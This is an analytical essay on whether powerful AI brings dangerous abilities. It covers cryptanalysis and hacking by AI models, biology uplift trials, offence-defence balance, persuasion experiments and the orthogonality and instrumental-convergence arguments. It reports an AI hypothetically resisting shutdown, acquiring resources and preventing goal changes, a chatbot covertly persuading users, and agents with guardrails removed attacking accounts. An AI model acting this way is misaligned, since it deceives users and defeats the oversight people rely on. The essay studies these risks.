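Google DeepMind's agents went further in November 2026 and improved the methods themselves. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that they made the best known attack on a 1,024-bit signature scheme 1,600 times more efficient, under certain conditions. They also found a way to attack many keys of the same length together, which cut the average work for each additional key by a factor of 30. The researchers presented this as a way to stress-test future standards, and it does serve that purpose.

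Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, an unexploited symmetry in the underlying mathematics. The model found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The person overseeing the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave it advice about managing the project.

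That last detail matters more for misuse than the size of the improvement, because specialist knowledge used to limit who could do this kind of work, and here the model supplied it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July. Someone with worse intentions could have spent the same $100,000 and told nobody, although they would have gained nothing in this case because HAWK was not yet in use.

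The same model also made the best attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical and does not affect the full cipher. But Anthropic notes that a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

Research of this sort can also strengthen confidence. In late November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two American standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, one paper describes an attack that is faster in theory, while the other three increase the company's confidence in a different family of lattice schemes. At the sizes people use, the attack is much slower than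 existing ones. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports an independent panel's estimate that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits.

The danger is most immediate in ordinary software. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws, without help, in almost every piece of software its researchers tested it on, including several major encryption libraries. The flaws were programmers' mistakes in programs people rely on, and Anthropic also reports that models now find bugs faster than people can sort, check and repair them. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to vetted organisations, which suggests that the model's abilities are not purely defensive. In computer security, then, the premise about abilities already holds. Whether repairs can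 keep up with attacks remains open, but that question belongs to the premise about defences.

### Biology

The evidence in biology is less direct, partly because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment. Benign research can certainly turn up dangerous knowledge. For example, scientists accidentally engineered a strain of mousepox that killed even naturally resistant mice, and about half of those that had been vaccinated. It is much harder to establish whether AI gives such knowledge to people who could not otherwise use it.

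The companies' own decisions are one kind of evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model, aimed mainly at biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar step that July with its ChatGPT agent. According to the agent's system card, which sets out the product's risks, the company was treating the system as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

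These decisions show that people with access to the models, and a commercial reason to release them with as few restrictions as possible, thought the danger was plausible. That doesn't prove the danger was real, since a company may be unable to rule it out only because its tests are too easy. A model can score well on written questions about virology without being much help to someone doing lab work.

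Randomised trials address that gap. The largest in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet for harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

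Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on its main measure. The individual tasks are a little more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, although even that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. The trial is still strong evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an amateur into a competent virologist within weeks.

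The effect has grown faster on written and computer-based tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biology experts and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat, some with help from GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with newer models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices who had only the internet.

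So AI had become a great help with the written part of the work before it helped much in the laboratory. An optimist can reasonably cite the laboratory trial as evidence that the danger from amateurs was small in 2025. But it would be odd for an optimist who expects a virtual biologist to cite the trial as evidence about powerful AI, because models with so little effect on laboratory work were clearly not virtual biologists. If the trial shows that AI can't transform laboratory work, it also counts against the forecast of cures.

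### Nielsen's argument

The physicist Michael Nielsen gives the most general form of the dual-use argument in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks a deep understanding of nature is inherently dual-use. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Physicists could not have learned the physics that led to transistors without also learning the physics that led to these weapons. On this view, an AI system that discovers many helpful truths will also discover dangerous ones closely related to them.

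Nielsen then asks whether some of those truths amount to a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has called the idea that such technologies exist the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, so that immune systems might fail to recognise them. If recipes for ruin exist, scientists might take centuries to find them or might never find them. AI that greatly speeds up science would find them sooner and would also reduce the skill and money people need to use them.

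Nielsen argues that alignment therefore does not remove the danger. Even if every leading company builds systems that refuse dangerous requests, the knowledge of how to build capable systems will still spread. Armies, some open-source developers and people who value truth above caution will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge elsewhere, or not at all. He adds that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than restricted ones, because understanding reality is a clear target for developers, whereas people have to keep negotiating what behaviour is acceptable.

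This is why Nielsen complains that writers on existential risk have focused on machines that escape human control, which has led readers who find such machines far-fetched to dismiss the whole danger. He bases this on his experience of such conversations rather than on a survey, so it is unclear how many people have made that mistake. He also thinks that alignment researchers make AI easier to sell and so bring the dangerous discoveries closer. This claim is much more contentious, because AI systems acting on their own could do great harm even in a world with no recipes for ruin.

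A good reply to the claim about alignment is that people sometimes recognise a dangerous technology before they build it, as did the biologists who publicly gave up their work on mirror life. An AI system that understood the world better than people do should be able to recognise such technologies earlier, and its makers could train it not to pursue them. This would work if a few careful organisations controlled all the most capable systems, but not if someone who wanted to know how to build such a technology had a comparable system. The disagreement therefore depends on how widely powerful AI spreads.

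The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a recipe for human extinction exists, because no one can show that it does. Nielsen acknowledges that models of this danger are still crude, and compares them to the rival models of climate change in the early twentieth century. But the premise that beneficial abilities also serve harmful uses doesn't depend on such a recipe. A discovery that let a small group kill a million people would be enough, and understanding disease is a shorter step from that than from human extinction.

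### Can the benefits come without the dangerous abilities?

Optimists have several ways to resist the premise without giving up their forecasts. How well each one works depends largely on whether a model's weights, the numbers set in training that define the model, are public. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run, change and share the model, and the developer can't take it back.

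AI ability may be uneven. A model could be superb at mathematics and mediocre at virology, and Amodei himself expects intelligence to help much more with some tasks than with others. So far, though, AI has advanced quickly where a computer can check the answer, which is not reassuring because hacking is one of those areas. A computer can confirm a factorisation with a single division, and it can test a program meant to break into a system by running it. Experiments on living cells can take weeks and give ambiguous results. If this pattern continues, dangerous software skills will arrive early, while dangerous biological skills will be delayed along with cures. Publishing a model's weights makes little difference here, since a model that is bad at virology is bad at it for everyone, at least until someone trains it further.

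Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is the most promising reply for models with public weights, because users can't unlock knowledge the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such material, far better than earlier methods had achieved. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it with a question, and a model that can search the scientific literature can find such information itself.

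Filtering also becomes less convincing as the forecasts become more ambitious. These models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and could work out little beyond their training data. Amodei's virtual biologist would make new discoveries, and if it could work out how to defeat a new virus, it could probably also work out much of what a filter had removed. In computer security there is hardly anything to filter, because the ability to find flaws comes from understanding programs, which is what customers pay for.

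Refusals are the safeguard that most users encounter. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that watch for them, and close the accounts of people who persist. These measures work best against requests with no innocent purpose. They work badly in computer security, where a request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, and refusing both would mainly weaken the owner's defenses. Vetting customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, avoids this problem by judging people instead of requests. Refusals are also unreliable in biology. In the 2026 study of novices working at a computer, about nine in ten reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

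Once a model's weights are public, refusals give almost no protection against a determined user. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Shrivu Shankar ran a similar test in security. He set about 100 AI agents, running on hardware he controlled and with their guardrails removed, to attack his own online accounts. TLDR Dev (2026) reports that within five hours, and for about $210 in computing, they had broken into five of the less important accounts, tried to trick people 16 times and compiled a file of sensitive personal data. They got in through old software flaws and attacks on passwords. Any competent criminal could have used these methods, but few would do as much work as 100 assistants do in five hours for that price.

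The remaining reply is that knowledge is not enough, because making a weapon and using it effectively also require practice, equipment and luck that no text can supply. Nielsen notes that at least two people have worked out plausible designs for a homemade nuclear weapon, but as far as anyone knows nobody has built one, perhaps because the fissile material is so hard to get. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, had scientifically trained members and, according to the historian Charles Townshend, enough sarin to kill more than four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. The trial with 153 novices also supports this reply.

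This reply applies equally to public and private models, because the obstacle is laboratory work rather than software. That makes it the strongest defence against an amateur with a downloaded model, but it doesn't help against attacks carried out entirely on computers. It is harder to say how long it will hold in biology. Amodei imagines AI giving orders to graduate students, who have years of training, so AI might direct them very well and still be of little use to a beginner. But he also expects AI to control laboratory robots, which need no training. Someone who shares his forecast and relies on amateurs' lack of laboratory skill for safety has to believe that AI will run experiments well enough to compress a century of biology into a decade, while amateurs with access to the same systems remain about as helpless as they were in the summer of 2025.

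## Whether defences and slow institutions keep harm down

Other things besides a shortage of laboratory skill can stop a dangerous ability from doing harm. Defenders may repair a software flaw or vaccinate a population before an attack does much damage. Institutions may also change so slowly that new abilities have little effect of any kind for years. Optimists who accept that powerful AI will have dangerous abilities often rely on one of these possibilities. Both bear on the premise that defences will not cancel the harm.

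### How the balance between attack and defence shifts

Military theorists compare what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender has spent. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the offence-defence balance is 3 to 1, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). The question is relevant to AI because AI often lets attackers and defenders do much more of what they already do, such as searching programs for flaws.

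Their model of cyberattacks starts with a system that contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side searches independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

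| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, the attackers benefit at first, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. As effort keeps growing, the defenders benefit, because they eventually find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where small defending armies leave gaps along a border and large ones fill them.

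The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every weak point and full cover is enough to stop an attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, the ship fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, 2.5 missiles get through. If both sides double their numbers, five get through. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

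For software, the model gives optimists a serious argument. If AI helps defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, attackers will eventually have few left to exploit. Automated tools may also lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. But Garfinkel and Dafoe warn in a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), that such tools could help attackers most before flaws become that scarce.

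The model also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a repair and every user has to install it, and Anthropic reports that people already can't keep up with the flaws its AI models find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the reassuring result depends on defenders investing. Leading technology companies do, but many other organisations lag behind. If the attacker's effort in the ten-flaw example rises from one to ten while the defender's stays at one, the number of usable flaws rises from 0.9 to nine.

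Biology looks worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. A vaccine usually covers one disease or a few related ones, so defenders could hardly prepare one for every pathogen someone might design. Cleaner indoor air works against many airborne pathogens at once, so it comes closer to the full cover that the model requires.

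Forecasts of the balance between attack and defence have a poor record. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made attacking much harder. Some people are reassured that death rates in war show no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people fight, and fear of retaliation can keep the peace even when attacking is easy.

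### The vulnerable world argument

Investing in defence helps only if a defence is possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if people invented something they couldn't defend against. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never putting them back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

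Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of scarce fissile material. A government that learned of this first might close its physics departments, but foreign scientists would soon rediscover the method. It might ban glass or batteries, but people would hide them. Sooner or later an extortionist, or someone merely curious, would destroy a city.

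The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

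Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it does not imply doom, because the world might leave the default condition in time. The thought experiment also weakens the argument that we will cope with future inventions because we have coped with all earlier ones, since we were partly lucky that bombs are hard to build.

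Leaving the default condition would also be dangerous. Bostrom thinks that general protection against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which a tyrant could also use. Narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, would protect against only some black balls.

The argument applies especially to people who expect a lot from AI. If AI brings a century of discoveries in a decade, people will draw from the urn about ten times as fast, and defences will need to arrive about ten times as fast too.

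### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to build those defences deliberately. *d/acc* (2025) sets out his programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help people do harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also argues that people should try to move the balance towards defence, whichever side it currently favours.

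Buterin illustrates the idea with a new virus in 2042. Scientists sequence it, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks, while filtered air is already slowing the spread. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months. These measures would work just as well whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

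Buterin wants these defences to be decentralised because a central authority can itself be dangerous. He also opposes giving up technological growth, because it has greatly benefited humanity and others would pursue it anyway. But he argues that spreading powerful technology widely without a special effort on defence would leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and taking power permanently.

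The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who told him that his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that superintelligence could arrive in about six. Although he is enthusiastic about technology, he accepts that slowing dangerous development may also be necessary if the timeline is that short. He would start with legal liability and, if that were not enough, prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

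The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* raises a different objection: there is no single balance to improve, because each conflict has its own, depending on who attacks whom and why. For example, a country might build impenetrable walls to keep out a neighbour's army. If another neighbour has contagious biological weapons, and has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, the walls remove that fear. The essay still supports carefully chosen defences, but argues that they would probably do little about rivalry between great powers, where peace depends more on diplomacy. Defences look more promising against a lone terrorist, because it is clear from the start who is defending.

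### AI as normal technology

Some people expect a great deal from AI and look for safety mainly in the society around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people and institutions shape its effects on society, and that keeping control of it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important.

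Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that the economic and social transformation will take decades because each stage of it has its own speed limit. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, and people then have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply written a year later, quotes some of their evidence: in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

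The reply objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI, and that a change can take a long time and still be unlike any earlier one. It also points to software, where adoption has been fast, and says that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. These are fair criticisms of the word "normal", but the argument that adoption is slow mostly still holds outside software. The time people will have to respond matters most to someone deciding whether to worry, and decades would be far better than years.

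Narayanan and Kapoor do heavily discount catastrophic misalignment, which they call by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later resolved the question. According to the reply, AI is more like nuclear war, whose probability depends on countless decisions that nobody has made yet. That comparison fits misuse well but misalignment less well, since experiments on AI systems could at least partly settle how likely misalignment is.

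In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to found STABL, a research organisation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains STABL's outlook with a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects. The top left contains technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe. The bottom right contains people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

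STABL belongs at the top right, where people take both seriously. In medicine, for example, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of the status quo answers that clinical trials take years, and often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether people could speed up drug testing, such as by doing more of it in computer simulations.

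People who hold this position still worry about risk, but they focus on society more than on the models. They expect AI to go on improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models, or keeping them out of the wrong hands, can be enough. They want many kinds of defence, and they call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Someone with this view might worry more about a hospital that can't work without its computers than about a chatbot's hidden goals. But they would still be worried enough to act now, so the view is not a counterexample to the claim that people who expect transformative AI should take its risks seriously.

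### If bottlenecks slow the benefits

A consistent forecast applies the same bottlenecks to AI's benefits and its harms, unless there is a reason to treat them differently. Suppose an optimist expects AI to cure most diseases within ten years, but dismisses the dangers because society changes slowly. The optimist has already assumed that trials, regulation and habit won't delay the cures much, so they have to name something that will hold back the harms but not the cures. A pessimist who expects catastrophe within a few years but cures only after several decades has to explain the difference too.

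Passing the test is possible, because helpful and harmful projects meet different obstacles. A new medicine and a criminal attack make a useful comparison:

| Obstacle | For a new medicine | For a criminal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and official approval | Often years of delay | None |
| Other people's habits | Doctors and patients must accept it | None, unless the victims have to cooperate |
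| Reliability | It must help many patients and harm few | One success in many attempts may be enough |
| Money and staff | A company can raise money and hire openly | The attacker must do both in secret |
| The law | Contracts and patents protect the work | Police try to stop it |
| Materials and laboratory skill | Necessary | Necessary for a biological attack, but not for hacking |

The first three rows favour the attacker. Slow institutions can make an attack worse, because rules that make companies careful may delay the defence but do not delay someone who ignores them. A vaccine needs trials, whereas the pathogen it is meant to stop does not. A bank tests a software repair before installing it, to avoid breaking its own systems, while an attacker can try a new method at once.

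Attackers are held back by a lack of money, staff and legal cover, and an optimist can appeal to these handicaps without contradiction. Powerful AI would reduce the need for money and staff, but attackers would still risk arrest and have difficulty getting materials. Governments have few of these handicaps, since they have money and staff and can often write the laws that would otherwise restrain them. The argument from attackers' weakness therefore applies mostly to criminals and terrorists.

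The symmetry holds much better for harms that depend on organisations adopting AI. A company can't replace most of its employees with AI before it has reorganised its work, and a ministry that wants to monitor a whole population has to connect its records and train its officials. If the benefits of AI take decades to spread, these harms should take a long time too. So the argument from slow adoption is a better answer to fears of sudden mass unemployment than to fears of an attack on the electricity grid.

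### What the persuasion experiments found

Persuasion is unusual because researchers have measured both a superhuman ability and how little it may achieve in ordinary life. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

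The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could earn a bonus of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

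The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their minds more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, which is evidence against the truth having a built-in advantage.

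AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to a fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence. But the effects faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months later.

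Other survey experiments had also suggested a large political danger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in a sample of 19,145 that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) then tested persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to a political argument. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

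Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anybody into a political argument. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so its small effect reflects scarce opportunities to persuade more than poor arguments.

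Real campaigns have met the same difficulty. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters whom chatbots texted in one 2026 American campaign replied. Even if each of those conversations had moved a voter by 13 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would have been about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterm elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election and an advertisement is not a conversation.

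Warnings can reduce the effect further. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy issues and found that showing people the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the conversation made it less persuasive on every issue. Just labelling it as AI had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning also helps. A school or public campaign can give a general warning, but full disclosure depends on the operator being honest or on someone enforcing the rules.

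An optimist can fairly cite persuasion as a dangerous ability that has so far done much less harm than laboratory results suggested. But the protection comes from people's limited attention, and software flaws and viruses can do damage without the victim's attention. The protection may also weaken against persuasion itself. Hundreds of millions of people now start conversations with chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models argue for. These companies already have their users' attention, and a shift of one percentage point would be enough to decide a close election.

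## Whether more capable AI is harder to control

Unlike a company's use of a chatbot to shift its customers' opinions, loss of control could happen without anyone choosing it or having bad intentions. The worry is that well-meaning developers will build an AI system whose goals differ from the ones they meant to give it, and that it will be too capable for them to stop.

The modern version of this argument depends on two theses, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named and defended.

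### Two theses about goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goals, which are the goals it pursues for their own sake. In principle, a brilliant system and a dim one could both have nearly any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Greater intelligence would make it better at counting sand, but wouldn't by itself give it a reason to do anything else. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

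The thesis is a reply to people who hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that hurting people is wrong and therefore not do it. Bostrom doesn't have to deny that there are moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. But the man could still be an excellent planner, and how much a system can affect the world depends on how well it plans.

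The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. A machine would have similar reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from changing its goal. A sand-counter, for example, would count less sand if someone reprogrammed it to write poetry.

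Both theses support the premise about use as it applies to AI systems. Orthogonality removes one reason for rejecting it, the hope that intelligence brings good behaviour. Instrumental convergence explains why a system with a harmless goal might still take things that people need. It also supports the premise that defences will not cancel the harm, because a system might resist being switched off, which is the most obvious defence against a misbehaving machine.

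Neither thesis shows how likely any of this is. Bostrom notes that orthogonality is about what is logically possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, complains that people treat it as evidence that hostile AI is probable. The complaint is fair, because a design can be possible and still be one that manufacturers choose not to build, such as a car without brakes.

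Bostrom made a stronger claim, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. This was plausible in 2012. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains why it is less plausible now. Developers first train language models on vast amounts of human writing, from which the models learn a good deal about human values. Developers therefore no longer have to write those values down from scratch, though a model can learn what people value without adopting those values as its own goals.

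### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the argument from these ideas to human extinction is invalid. They reconstruct it like this:

- Premise: AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- Premise: An agent can have any goals at all, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: Humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

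Müller and Cannon accept both premises only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. The prediction of superintelligence is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The claim about goals is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the word does change meaning between the premises, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, even if both premises are true.

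They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the claim about goals looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and abandon them, and someone brought up to count sand might well decide to stop. A system that greatly exceeds human thinking in almost every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why the system would escape human control. Chess programs already play far better than people, but they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply and the people who could switch it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to consider those things should also be able to consider whether winning is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo,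 the program that mastered the board game Go. Writers who worry about AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The best reply comes from the mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent system could think about ethics, but argues that it would have to judge any new goal by the one it already has. A system built to maximise paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would produce more paperclips. It almost never would, so the system would keep its goal, even if it fully understood every argument for ecosystems.

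On this account, the distinction between the two kinds of thought is not arbitrary. Being switched off would affect how many games the Go program wins, so that possibility is relevant to its goal. By the program's own standard, it is false that some things are more important than winning. Häggström adds that intelligence helps an agent reject false beliefs as well as find true ones.

Häggström describes a case in which the paperclip system would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the system and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the system adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The system agrees because this will result in more paperclips. Even this reflection on goals serves the original goal, so he sees no need for a separate, non-instrumental kind of intelligence.

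Häggström's reply would fail if three contested claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out. He also admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

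Even if all three claims were true, acting on the true morality might not be good for us. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a machine that correctly concludes that only pleasure matters, and then converts everything, including our brains, into whatever material experiences the most pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

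Müller and Cannon are right that the two short premises don't establish the conclusion. But their objection is only partly reassuring, because a system that can reflect on its goals won't necessarily arrive at good ones. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists could reflect on their goals and still pursued harmful ones. And if a system can reason its way out of a bad goal, it can presumably reason its way out of a good one, which would make alignment less secure. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, that an AI system's goals might change over time but settle at one of a limited number of points. Developers would then have to start the system near a good one.

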